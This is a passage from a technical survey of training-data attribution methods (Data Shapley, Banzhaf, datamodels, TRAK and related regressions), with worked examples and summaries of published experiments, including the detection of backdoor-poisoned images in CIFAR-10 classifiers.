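The semivalues differ only in how they weight the three columns. Leave-one-out uses (0, 0, 1), Data Shapley (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), Data Banzhaf (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and Beta(4,1) (2/3, 4/15, 1/15). For $v_2$ the weights make no difference, because $b$ always adds 1 and the others always add 0. The scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$, in that order, are:

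| Semivalue | Scores for $v_1$ | Scores for $v_2$ | Values for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Data Shapley | 5/6, −1/6, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 |
| Data Banzhaf | 3/4, −1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1, 0 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 |
| Beta(4,1) | 13/15, −2/15, 2/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 13/30, 13/30, 1/3 |

The columns differ in what is measured and the rows in which other data are present, and changing one can't replace changing the other. For accuracy, $a$ and $b$ tie under all four semivalues, which hides their different roles, so switching from Data Shapley to Data Banzhaf doesn't turn a whole-model value into an explanation of a single prediction.

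The column for $v_1$ also shows how much the weights matter for a single query. The correct answer is worth 1, and the scores add up to 1 under Data Shapley, 3/4 under Data Banzhaf and 1.4 under Beta(4,1). The score of example $c$ changes most. This example helps only when it is the sole training example, and it plays no part in labelling $v_1$ in the trained model. Its score is 0 under leave-one-out, 1/3 under Data Shapley, 2/3 under Beta(4,1) and about 0.89 under Beta(16,1), where $a$ scores 0.95.

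### Identical copies

Suppose the model answers a query correctly exactly when its training data includes at least one of two identical copies of a record. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, as it did for the two patients with the same record. The other semivalues give a copy credit whenever the subset it joins lacks the other copy. This has probability 1/2 under both Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf, so each copy scores 1/2.

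The two methods part ways with more copies. With $k$ copies, each copy matters only if all the others are absent. Data Shapley gives each of them $1/k$ and Data Banzhaf $1/2^{k-1}$:

| Copies | Leave-one-out, each | Data Shapley, each | Data Banzhaf, each | Beta(16,1), each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/10 | 0.002 | 0.64 |

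Ten copies together score 1 under Data Shapley, about 0.02 under Data Banzhaf and 6.4 under Beta(16,1). Data Banzhaf therefore treats heavily duplicated evidence almost the same way leave-one-out does, even though it is known for averaging over all subsets. Beta(16,1) discounts copies much less because the subsets it weights most rarely contain two of them.

In a data market, sharing the credit means both patients get paid, but it also gives them a reason to submit copies. Under Data Shapley, a patient who submits the record nine times while the other submits it once gets nine tenths of the credit instead of half.

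### Scores about models that nobody trained

The main argument for averaging over smaller subsets is that it gives credit to examples that have copies. Large training sets contain many near-copies, so leave-one-out scores near 0 are common even where the data as a whole matter a great deal. If every example supporting a prediction scores 0 because each has a substitute, the explanation shows the reader none of the evidence the prediction rests on.

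Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, object that Data Shapley measures an example's average contribution to models trained on different subsets, while people usually want to know its contribution to the one model that was trained on all the data and deployed. They accept that the average might be used to approximate that contribution, but warn that the two can differ considerably, especially when the result depends on the random starting point of training or the order of the data.

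With 1,000 training examples, Data Shapley places a tenth of its weight on subsets of fewer than 100. Small subsets tend to supply far more than their share of the score, because adding an example changes a small training set more than a large one. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, make this precise for a market where each participant owns a whole dataset. They assume that the utility depends smoothly on the mix of the pooled data and that the other owners are random draws from one population. Adding a fixed dataset to the data of $k$ other owners then changes the utility by roughly $c/k$, where $c$ depends on the size of the dataset and on how it differs from the rest in ways that matter for the utility. Averaging over all sizes in a market of $I$ owners gives

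$$\phi_i \approx \frac{c}{I}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}\right),$$

which shrinks like $\log I / I$. With 1,000 owners the sum in brackets is about 7.5, and its first 31 terms already come to 4.0. So by this formula, more than half of a dataset's Shapley value comes from models trained on the data of at most 31 of the 999 other owners. The approximation is least accurate for small groups, so the exact share is uncertain, but a large part of the score clearly concerns models unlike the one in use.

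The same formula suggests that the choice of semivalue matters little when the effect of a dataset falls as $c/k$ at every size, because all semivalues are then proportional to the constant $c$ and produce the same ranking. The running example doesn't follow this pattern, since the dataset $c$ there helps only when no other data is present. Single queries with a yes-or-no output can easily behave this way, because one close neighbour can determine the answer, whereas average performance over many queries tends to change more gradually.

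Leave-one-out also depends on more than the trained model, since it compares that model with one trained without the example. The second model is the one that would exist if the example had been missing, so the comparison shows what someone needs to know before deleting a record. A patient who asks what would change if she withdrew her data should get the leave-one-out effect, on one prediction or on overall performance as she prefers. Someone who has to divide a fixed fee among holders of overlapping records needs Data Shapley, whose scores credit substitutes and add up to a known total. Reporting both scores helps explain a prediction. An example with a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a positive Shapley score has a substitute in the data or, like $c$, helps only when most of the data are missing. Deleting it together with its likely substitutes and retraining can show which.

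### Small subsets and training noise

Researchers have proposed other semivalues mainly because these ranked training examples more reliably, and nearly all of this work valued data for the whole model. Kwon and Zou favour small subsets for a statistical reason. As subsets grow, the average marginal effect of an example usually shrinks, while the variance of its estimate grows roughly with the square of the subset size, at least for subsets that are small compared with the whole dataset. The effect therefore becomes harder to distinguish from noise. They took 200 training examples, flipped a tenth of the labels, and compared the average marginal effects of clean and mislabelled examples on accuracy. The gap was wide for small subsets, but above a size of 150 the confidence bands of the two groups overlapped in every dataset they show. Data Shapley gives these uninformative sizes the same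 weight as all others.

They then tested the weights on 15 classification datasets with logistic regression. To find flipped labels, they split the values into two clusters and flagged every example whose value was below the centre of the lower cluster. The average F1 of the flags was 0.458 for Beta(16,1), 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. Using only an example's effect when added to a single other example, the extreme case of favouring small subsets, gave 0.442. They also trained on a quarter of the data, picking examples in proportion to their positive values. Average accuracy was 75.7% for both Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1), 74.9% for Data Shapley and 56.4% for leave-one-out, compared with 72.2% for random picks.

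Data Shapley did slightly better in one task, in which Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-valued examples from the full dataset step by step. They think this is because Data Shapley also takes large subsets into account, which resemble the dataset during the removal. Their result is stronger evidence for weighting subset sizes to suit the question than for favoring small subsets in general.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, studied a different source of noise. Neural networks start from random parameters and train on the data in random order, so training twice on the same subset gives different accuracies. Wang and Jia valued 20 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley, which is almost no agreement, compared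 with 0.856 for Data Banzhaf.

Wang and Jia prove that Data Banzhaf tolerates the largest disturbance of any semivalue before the order of two clearly distinguishable examples can flip. This disturbance, measured jointly over the accuracies of models trained on all possible subsets, grows as $2^{n/2}$ for Data Banzhaf and stays constant for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out ranks two examples by comparing two models, so errors in two accuracies can reverse the order. Data Banzhaf compares half of all possible models, those whose training set contains exactly one of the two examples, and reversing the order requires shifting their accuracies by an average of half the gap between the examples' values. The guarantee covers the worst possible noise, which they list as a limitation, since ordinary training noise doesn't concentrate on the two models that matter most.

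Data Banzhaf also makes better use of each trained model, because every model contributes to the score of every training example. The method draws random subsets, including each example with probability 1/2, and trains one model on each subset. The estimate for example $i$ is the average utility of the subsets that contain $i$ minus the average utility of those that don't. Wang and Jia show that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with an estimator of this form.

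A stable ranking of training examples can still be a poor one, and Data Banzhaf's practical results are mixed. When Wang and Jia sampled training examples in proportion to their values, Data Banzhaf had the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of 13 datasets, often by a percentage point or less. In detecting flipped labels, it came first on 6 of the 13. On a fraud dataset, its F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for Data Shapley. Wang and Jia measured utility as accuracy on a held-out set. The methods may rank differently when explaining the output for a single query, which varies more from run to run but can also be affected more by one training example.

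Neither Beta Shapley nor Data Banzhaf settled the choice of weights. Wang and Jia report that Beta Shapley became numerically unstable with 1,000 or more training examples, so they left it out for their four largest datasets. Later researchers generalised Data Banzhaf to the weighted Banzhaf value, which allows inclusion probabilities other than 1/2. Li and colleagues conclude from this line of work that Beta Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values often do better than Data Shapley in practice.

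They now argue against linearity, a property all semivalues share. They score a ranking by adding examples in order and summing the utility after each addition. A random search quickly found two utilities over four examples where each utility's Shapley ranking is the best possible for that utility, but the Shapley ranking for their sum is the worst possible for the sum. If the two utilities came from two queries, adding scores that rank the data perfectly for each query would produce the worst ranking for the pair. The summed scores are still correct, but ranking by them fails as a way to decide the order in which to add data, a problem close to data selection. Giving up linearity would also break the exact link between single-query scores and whole-model values.

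### A network that predicts Shapley values for each query

*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies Data Shapley to single predictions to pay data providers for each use of a model. Each provider receives a share of the user's fee for a prediction in proportion to their data's Shapley value for it. The utility $u_v(S)$ is the probability that a model trained on $S$ gives to the label chosen by the full model. That label may be wrong, in which case providers are paid for data that led the model into a mistake. The utility therefore suits explaining the output better than measuring useful contribution. It is also unclear how the payment rule should handle negative scores. If a fee for $v_1$ were split in proportion to the Shapley scores in the running example, the owner of $b$ would owe a sixth of it.

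Their method trains a second network, the explainer, which takes a query and a label and outputs one score per training example. It needs no true Shapley values to learn from. Data Shapley scores are also the solution of a regression: among all scores with the right total, they are the ones whose sums best predict $u_v(S) - u_v(\varnothing)$, if each subset that is neither empty nor full gets the weight

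$$k(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

Each training step draws a query, a label and a subset, trains the original kind of model on that subset, and adjusts the explainer so that its scores for the subset's members add up to the observed utility. A correction then spreads any gap between the scores' total and $u_v(D) - u_v(\varnothing)$ equally over the training examples. After training, the explainer can score a new query in one pass.

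Sun and colleagues motivate this by saying that earlier methods must retrain many models for each new query. Those methods could instead store the models trained on subsets and run each new query through all of them. The explainer avoids that storage and the many extra predictions, but it gives only an approximation, and Sun and colleagues do not measure its error against exact values.

The experiments use only 100 training images at a time, from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. To test the scores, the researchers removed the images with the highest scores for a query, retrained, and recorded the loss on that query. A higher loss means the prediction depended more on the removed images. After removing the top 10%, the average loss on MNIST was 4.01 for the basic method and 1.06 for FreeShap, the best of the five methods they compared it with. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 4.52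 and 2.25. Training the explainer on MNIST took 2,353 seconds, compared with 15,731 for their implementation of Data Shapley and 1,628 for FreeShap.

The comparison doesn't isolate the explainer's contribution. For all five rival methods, Sun and colleagues computed values from accuracy on the entire test set and then used them for each query. Those values measure how training data affects the whole model, but the test was about explaining single predictions, so the rivals would probably have lost even with perfect estimates.

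The test is also coarse. The 100 training images were split evenly among ten classes, so removing the top 10% can delete the query's entire class. One variant of the method gives all images of a class the same score for a given query. At 10% it reached losses of 5.16 on MNIST and 6.87 on CIFAR-10, higher than the variant that scores each image separately. Guessing evenly among ten labels would give a loss of 2.3, so the retrained models were confidently wrong, as expected after training on few or no images of the right class. A rule that removes every image with the query's label might do just as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. The results at 5% are a better test of individual scores, because the method must choose among images of the class. There the basic method reached higher losses than FreeShap, 1.20 versus 0.92 on MNIST and 3.33 versus 1.65 on CIFAR-10.

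### Data Shapley for one training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues respond to their own objection about untrained models with In-Run Data Shapley, which assigns credit during the training of the model in question. At training step $t$, a small batch $B_t$ of examples moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. For each step, they ask how much the query's loss would have fallen if only a subset of the batch had contributed to the update. That fall in loss is the subset's utility, and an example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

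Because a single step changes the loss only slightly, a linear approximation is often good enough. With the sign set so that positive scores help, it gives

$$\phi_i(u_v) \approx \sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \eta_t\; g_v(\theta_t)^{\top} g_i(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the step, and $g_v$ and $g_i$ are the gradients of the loss on the query and on the training example. An example earns credit each time its own gradient points in a direction that also lowers the query's loss. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, a small language model, the linear approximation of a step's effect was generally off by less than 10%.

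Under this approximation, an example's marginal effect within a step doesn't depend on which other examples are in the batch. The choice of weights therefore doesn't matter, and leave-one-out, Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf all give the same score. A more accurate version adds a curvature term for interactions between pairs of examples, which reduces the credit given to examples with close copies in the same batch. Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf still agree with each other in this version because each counts half of every pairwise interaction, which is also why they agree on two identical copies.

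The method describes the actual run, including its random data order, but doesn't predict the result of retraining. Each step starts from the parameters that the full data had produced up to that point, so an early example's score leaves out its indirect effect on later training. Two copies of a text at different steps can also get different scores, since the model may learn most of the content from the first copy.

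Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a large, varied text collection, after excluding copyrighted material. The linear version took hardly longer than ordinary training, and the version with interactions took about twice as long. To test single-query scores, they had GPT-4 rewrite a training text, such as a Wikipedia passage about a musician, to varying degrees and used the results as queries. When the query was only a story on a similar topic, the original text ranked about 142nd on average among some 320,000 training texts. Influence functions ranked it 292nd, and a method based on shared words ranked it about 20,900th. Wang and colleagues conclude that owners may deserve payment even for outputs that copy none of their wording. The scores support a connection between the text and the output, but whether a rank of 142nd should earn money depends on the market's rules.

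The same method also gives each training text a value for the whole model when its scores are added up over a validation set, which linearity allows. In the version with interactions, about 16% of the training texts had negative totals. A model retrained without the negative-valued texts needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a given test loss.

The method requires the queries before training starts, because it compares gradients as training proceeds. A validation set is usually available by then, so whole-model valuation is the easier use. Most outputs that need explaining turn up after deployment. For these, Wang and colleagues suggest saving intermediate versions of the model and approximating the scores from them. A developer who wants to explain later outputs this way has to plan for it before the run begins.

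## Average marginal effects and datamodels, which are estimated by regression

A developer can also prepare for questions about a deployed model's outputs by training many extra models in advance, each on a random subset of the data. When a query arrives, the developer runs every stored model on it and uses regression to estimate how the outputs depend on which training examples were included. Average marginal effects and datamodels are both estimated this way.

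### From retrained models to regression weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance by tossing a coin for each example.
2. Train a model on each subset.
3. Record each model's output for the query $v$.
4. Regress these outputs on which examples each subset included.

Let $I_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the subset $S$ and 0 if not. The regression looks for the intercept $\gamma_0$ and weights $\gamma_i$ that bring

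$$\gamma_0 + \sum_{i=1}^n \gamma_i I_i$$

as close as possible to $u_v(S)$, measured by the average squared error.

Suppose each example enters the subset independently with probability $p$. The inclusions are then uncorrelated, so each weight is simply the covariance of $I_i$ with the output, divided by the variance of $I_i$. Write $E_i^{+}$ for the expected output when $i$ is in the subset and $E_i^{-}$ for the expected output when it is not. The overall mean is $pE_i^{+} + (1-p)E_i^{-}$, which gives

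$$\gamma_i = \frac{pE_i^{+} - p\left[pE_i^{+} + (1-p)E_i^{-}\right]}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)\left(E_i^{+} - E_i^{-}\right)}{p(1-p)} = E_i^{+} - E_i^{-}.$$

The other examples are drawn the same way whether or not $i$ is present, so the difference is the expected change in output when $i$ is added to a random subset of them. This is the average marginal effect (AME) of $i$ at $p$. At $p = 1/2$ every subset is equally likely, so the weight is the Data Banzhaf score.

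This derivation doesn't assume that the output is a linear function of the inclusions. Even if the line fits badly, its weights approach the true average marginal effects with enough models, though that can mean training a lot of them. With a yes-or-no output and $p = 1/2$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of up to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ models, so it may take 40,000 models for an effect of 0.01 to reach two standard errors.

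### Where a linear fit goes wrong

For $v_1$ in the three-example classifier, the regression over all eight subsets has an intercept of 1/4 and weights of 3/4 for $a$, −1/4 for $b$ and 1/4 for $c$. These weights equal the Data Banzhaf scores.

| Training subset | Prediction of the linear fit | True output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 0 |
| $\{a\}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\{b\}$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\{c\}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
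| $\{a,b\}$ | 3/4 | 1 |
| $\{a,c\}$ | 5/4 | 1 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 1 | 1 |

The fit accounts for 73% of the variance in the outputs but is wrong for five of the eight subsets. For $\{b,c\}$ it predicts 1/4, although the classifier trained on that subset always gets $v_1$ wrong. Example $c$ adds 1 when it is the only training example and nothing otherwise, but the linear fit adds the same 1/4 for every subset that contains $c$.

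The weights also depend on the inclusion probability $p$. They are $1 - p(1-p)$ for $a$, $-p(1-p)$ for $b$ and $(1-p)^2$ for $c$. The weight of $c$ is 0.81 when subsets contain a tenth of the data on average and 0.01 when they contain nine tenths. Averaging the formulas over all $p$ between 0 and 1 gives the Data Shapley scores, which are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3.

### Mixing inclusion probabilities

A single value of $p$ can miss the subset sizes at which a prediction changes. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the AME, shows this with a poisoning attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker puts a red square on 50 of the 50,000 training images and gives them a wrong label, so that the model learns to give that label to any image with the square. On a test image with the square, the model's score for the wrong label did not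 change when up to half of the training data was removed at random. The leave-one-out effect of each poisoned image was therefore close to zero. The score changed only when the model was trained on roughly 10% to 50% of the data, a range that nobody could have known in advance.

Lin and colleagues therefore draw a new $p$ for each subset. The simple regression then no longer works, because the presence of one example makes it more likely that $p$ was high and that others are present too. Values of $p$ near 1/2 would also count for more than values near 0 or 1. To fix both problems, they replace the 1 for an included example with $1/p$ and the 0 for an excluded one with $-1/(1-p)$. For any given $p$, this variable averages zero, so the variables for different examples are uncorrelated again. Its product with the output, also for a given $p$, averages $E_i^{+} - E_i^{-}$. Every drawn $p$ therefore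 counts equally, and the regression weight is the AME divided by the constant $\kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[1/(p(1-p))\right]$.

Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are fewer models than training examples. Lin and colleagues use LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. If only $k$ of the $n$ examples have any effect, the number of models needed to estimate the weights to a given precision grows as $k \log n$. This assumption suits an unusual query that depends on a few training examples. It is harder to defend for test-set accuracy, because examples that each matter to only a few queries still affect the average. The AME can use either a single prediction or test-set accuracy as its utility, but their experiments concentrate on specific predictions.

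The guarantee for LASSO doesn't cover Data Shapley, where $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, because $1/p$ and $1/(1-p)$ can then be arbitrarily large and $\kappa$ is infinite. Lin and colleagues instead draw $p$ between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. They prove that the resulting scores lie within a distance of $4\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the Shapley scores if utilities are between 0 and 1 and never fall when data are added. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is 0.32, which is loose for scores that add up to at most 1. In tests on simulated data and on a small set of handwritten digits, their estimator had the smallest errors when few models were available. On the digits, KernelSHAP, an older regression method, was slightly more accurate, but only with more than 50 models per training example.

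### Tracing wrong predictions to poisoned images

The poisoning experiments can test whether the AME identifies the right examples because the researchers planted the cause. For CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, they trained about 12,500 models on random subsets and ran a regression for each mislabelled query. To decide which weights were large enough to count, they gave every training image a dummy variable with the same distribution as its real one but no connection to what the models had trained on. The dummies' weights showed how large a weight could become by chance, and the researchers used them to set a threshold. Of the images that passed it, 97% were poisoned, but the method found only 54% of the poisoned images.

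Lin and colleagues found more of them, 87%, using about 18,700 models. They made each one by briefly training the full model further on one subset. This takes less compute than training from scratch, but the full model has already learned from the images that the subset leaves out, so the new model's outputs don't show what training without those images would have produced. On ImageNet, they grouped 1.2 million images into 5,025 sources by web address and poisoned five sources. Using about 740 models, they flagged 78% of the poisoned sources and no clean ones.

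Another CIFAR-10 test used three simultaneous attacks, each with its own trigger and 20 poisoned images. For a query with one of the triggers, 96% to 97% of the selected images belonged to the attack that used that trigger. The poison detector SCAn grouped nearly all the poisoned images together, whichever attack the query came from. Valuing images by their effect on overall accuracy couldn't separate the attacks either, because each image gets the same value for every query.

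### Datamodels of CIFAR-10 classifiers

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a similar regression, but their aim is to predict the output for a query from any list of included training examples, so they judge the fitted function by its predictions. They use linear functions with an intercept, fitted with a LASSO penalty whose strength they set for each query using models held out from the fit.

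*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* uses the margin as the model output because correctness would discard information about the model's confidence, and least squares handles yes-or-no outcomes poorly. For each fraction of the training data, it samples subsets of the same size instead of including examples independently. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1.5 million networks trained on 10% of the data, 750,000 on 20%, 300,000 on half and 600,000 on 75%. Training a network on half the data took 17 seconds on one graphics processor. The networks for each fraction could be used to fit 60,000 datamodels, one for every test image and every training image. The datamodel for a training image used only networks trained without that image.

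Ilyas and colleagues then drew new half-size subsets, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins for each test image. The datamodels' predictions correlated with these averages at more than 0.99. The correlation is this high partly because it pools many test images. Some images have high margins whichever subset is used, and a separate intercept for each image can capture this. The relationship is still strongly linear for three randomly chosen images that they plot separately.

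Averaging over 100 networks also matters. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured how much outputs vary for the same type of network on CIFAR-10. For the median query, the variance between training runs on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance due to changing the subset. At that ratio, perfect predictions of the expected output for one query would have a correlation of only 0.48 with single runs, and 0.98 with averages of 100 runs. If the ratio was similar in the earlier experiment, differences between queries must partly explain its figure of more than 0.99.

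Randomness in training limits what a datamodel can explain. Ilyas and colleagues stress that datamodels describe what a training procedure tends to produce, not one particular model. When a deployed model mislabels a photograph, the mistake may come partly from the model's random starting weights or the order of the training data, and no training example accounts for that part.

The penalty greatly improves prediction accuracy. Datamodels fitted with 300,000 models and no penalty made worse predictions for new subsets than those fitted with only 10,000 models and a well-chosen penalty. The datamodels were also accurate for some subsets unlike those used in the fit. When Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 selected images from the full training set, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96.

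The size of the subsets affects which training images get large weights. For a typical photograph, such as a plane against a blue sky, a subset with three quarters of the data almost always contains enough similar photographs that no single one appears to matter. A subset with a tenth of the data may contain too few, and the fit then spreads credit over all the similar photographs. An atypical image that depends on a handful of training images needs large subsets, because small ones usually omit those few images, which makes their effect hard to isolate. In one example in *Datamodels*, the 10% fit ranked near-duplicates of a test image at the top, while the 50% fit missed them.

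### Why fixed-size subsets leave the level of the weights open

When every subset has the same size, the regression determines only the differences between weights. For example, every half-size CIFAR-10 subset contains 25,000 images, so adding 0.001 to every weight and subtracting 25 from the intercept leaves all predictions for these subsets unchanged.

In the running example, weights of 1, 0 and 0 with an intercept of 0 perfectly predict all three outputs for $v_1$ on the subsets of size two. So do weights of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 with an intercept of 2/3. But for the full training set, the first fit correctly predicts 1, while the second predicts 2/3. The level of the weights therefore matters when the subset size changes, including when someone uses a datamodel to predict the effect of a deletion.

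A LASSO penalty fixes the level of the weights if it doesn't apply to the intercept. Among fits with identical predictions, it selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which has a median weight of zero. A weight of zero therefore means that an example has the same effect on the query as the median example. If most of the training set has no effect on the query, a zero weight means no effect. If nearly every example helps a little, the intercept absorbs the shared benefit, and an example that helps less than the median can get a negative weight.

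Subtracting the average output without an example from the average output with it doesn't recover the level either. In a subset of fixed size, another example takes the place of the missing one, so the score measures an example's effect relative to its replacements, and the scores sum to zero. For the subsets of size two, the scores are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for half-size subsets and correctness as the output, least-squares weights converge to a rescaled version of this difference as the number of models grows. In their tests, estimates of this kind predicted outputs much less well than datamodels did. They attribute the gap to the penalty, the number of models and the use of margins instead of correctness.

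### Turning datamodels into whole-model values

Each datamodel explains the prediction for one query and fills one column of the table of effects. Its weights measure the value of training examples for the whole model, here for the average margin, only after they are averaged with the weights for other queries. The level of each column is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the ranking of the examples, because shifting a column adds the same constant to every example's average.

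With plain least squares, averaging the weights over queries gives the same result as a single regression on the average output, but adding a penalty breaks this equality. When training examples are included independently and there are many models, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the amount is 0.02, and take two of the earlier examples whose row mean over 1,000 queries is 0.01. The one that adds 0.01 to every query gets a weight of zero each time, so its average is zero. The one that adds 1 to ten queries keeps a weight of 0.98 for those ten, so its average is 0.0098. The penalty is useful for explaining a single prediction, because readers often want a short list of examples, but it can assign zero value to data that help every query a little. To value data for the whole model, it is better to fit the regression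 directly to average performance, with a penalty chosen for that purpose.

### TRAK, an estimate from far fewer models

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) treat datamodels as an accurate standard that usually takes too much computation. TRAK replaces most of the retraining with gradients, in five steps.

The first step approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. The output is the log-odds of the correct label, $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives that label. With this output, the approximate model is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the output. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, and there may be billions, so the second step multiplies the gradients by a random matrix that shortens them to a few thousand entries while roughly preserving their inner products.

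Logistic regression has a well-known approximation for the effect of deleting one example, and the third step applies a simplified version of it:

$$\text{score}_i = \phi_v^{\top}\left(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-q_i).$$

Here $\phi_v$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients for the query and for training example $i$, the matrix $\Phi$ has one row $\phi_i$ for each training example, and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives to example $i$'s correct label. The formula closely resembles the influence function, with $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ in place of the Hessian.

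The fourth step averages over several models, each trained on a different random subset. This reduces noise, and the random subsets also help with duplicates, as they do for semivalues. The scores are therefore closer to an average marginal effect than to a leave-one-out effect on the full data. The last step moves all scores towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero, as LASSO does. Retrained models are still useful for choosing that amount.

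Across image and text classifiers, Park and colleagues found that TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. But the two methods can score training examples differently. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between TRAK scores from 100 models and datamodel weights was 0.26, counting only training images with a nonzero datamodel weight. The same correlation for influence functions was 0.03. Rank correlation counts disagreement among small weights as heavily as among large ones, so the two methods may agree better on the highest-ranked images than 0.26 suggests. Still, anyone who presents a TRAK list as the datamodel explanation of a prediction should check the main entries by retraining.

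### Estimation in 2025 and 2026

Retraining is still the main obstacle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that datamodels take a lot of compute and that TRAK is more efficient. Much recent work therefore tries to reduce the compute needed for estimates or to get more information from each retrained model. Vary and colleagues do the latter for tests of attribution methods. They estimate the training noise from two runs per subset and correct for it, which gives the accuracy of the usual five runs with two to five times fewer retrainings.

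Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, move computation from query time to a preparation stage. They run extra training steps from the trained model twice, once with one example weighted slightly more and once with it weighted slightly less. They store both sets of parameters, run each new query through both, and use the difference in output to estimate the example's influence. Queries need no gradients, but each needs two passes through the network for every training example or data source under study. With 1,000 sources that is 2,000 passes, so the method suits a model with few data sources better than one with millions of separate documents.

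They tested it only on a network with 110,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits. The method's linear datamodeling score, which measures how well summed scores rank the outputs of models trained on random subsets, was 0.49. Its correlation with actual leave-one-out effects was only 0.022, and the best competing methods did no better. A method can predict the effect of swapping large parts of the data reasonably well and still be almost useless for predicting the effect of deleting a single example. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that every method it compared on CIFAR-10 performed better when the training set under study was smaller.

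Adding up fixed scores causes errors that remain even when the scores take less compute to estimate. Suppose a model answers a query correctly exactly when four documents are all in its training data. At $p = 1/2$, each document has an average marginal effect of 1/8, and the linear fit has an intercept of −3/16. With all four documents present, the fit predicts 5/16, but the true value is 1. More retraining wouldn't reduce this error, because these are already the best possible linear weights.

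Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, replace the linear function with one that can represent such combinations. The simpler of their two versions adds up a few products, each with one factor per group of training data. With $I_a$, $I_b$ and $I_c$ marking which examples are present, the running example needs only two products:

$$u_{v_1} = I_a + I_c\,(1-I_a)(1-I_b).$$

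The classifier is right if $a$ is present, or if $c$ is present without $a$ or $b$. This formula gives the true output for all eight subsets, including $\{b,c\}$.

One reasoning task was designed to contain strong interactions between 24 groups of training data. Doubling the number of retrained models from 512 to 1,024 reduced the linear datamodel's normalised error on this task only from 0.69 to 0.67, while the error of the version based on products fell from 0.15 to 0.09. The advantage was smaller for Qwen2-7B, a language model, fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, where the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the results for new subsets and a single nonlinear datamodel explained 67%.

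On a news classification task, the linear fit estimated Data Banzhaf scores about as accurately as the nonlinear fits did, with a median relative error of 0.170 compared with 0.163 for the best nonlinear fit. This is consistent with the regression identity, by which a linear fit can recover average marginal effects even when its predictions for particular subsets are wrong. Nonlinear datamodels are most useful for predicting what happens when several groups are removed together. In the reasoning task, the best nonlinear model had about half the linear model's error when all the groups that taught one required step were removed. These experiments used at most a few dozen groups, which could represent the suppliers in a small data market but not the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 individually.

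## Why whole-model values can give a wrong explanation of one prediction

Explaining a prediction takes work for each new query, whether that means fitting another regression or comparing the query's gradient with every training gradient. A developer who already has a value for each training example may want to skip this and present the most valuable examples as the explanation. The argument behind the shortcut is:

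1. Example $i$ is valuable to the whole model.
2. The prediction for query $v$ came from that model.
3. So example $i$ helps explain the prediction for $v$.

Steps 1 and 2 can be true while step 3 is false, because the value is an average over queries. In the three-example classifier, $a$ and $b$ have the same value, so by this argument they should explain the label of $v_1$ equally well, but $b$ counts against that label.

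The argument would work if we also assumed that $i$ affects $v$ about as much as it affects the average query. This may well be true if all the queries resemble each other. But checking it requires computing the effect of $i$ on $v$, which the developer wanted to avoid.

### Effects concentrated on a few queries

A training example's whole-model value is most misleading when the example strongly affects a few queries and has no effect on the rest. The value then understates the example's effect on those few queries and overstates it on all the others.

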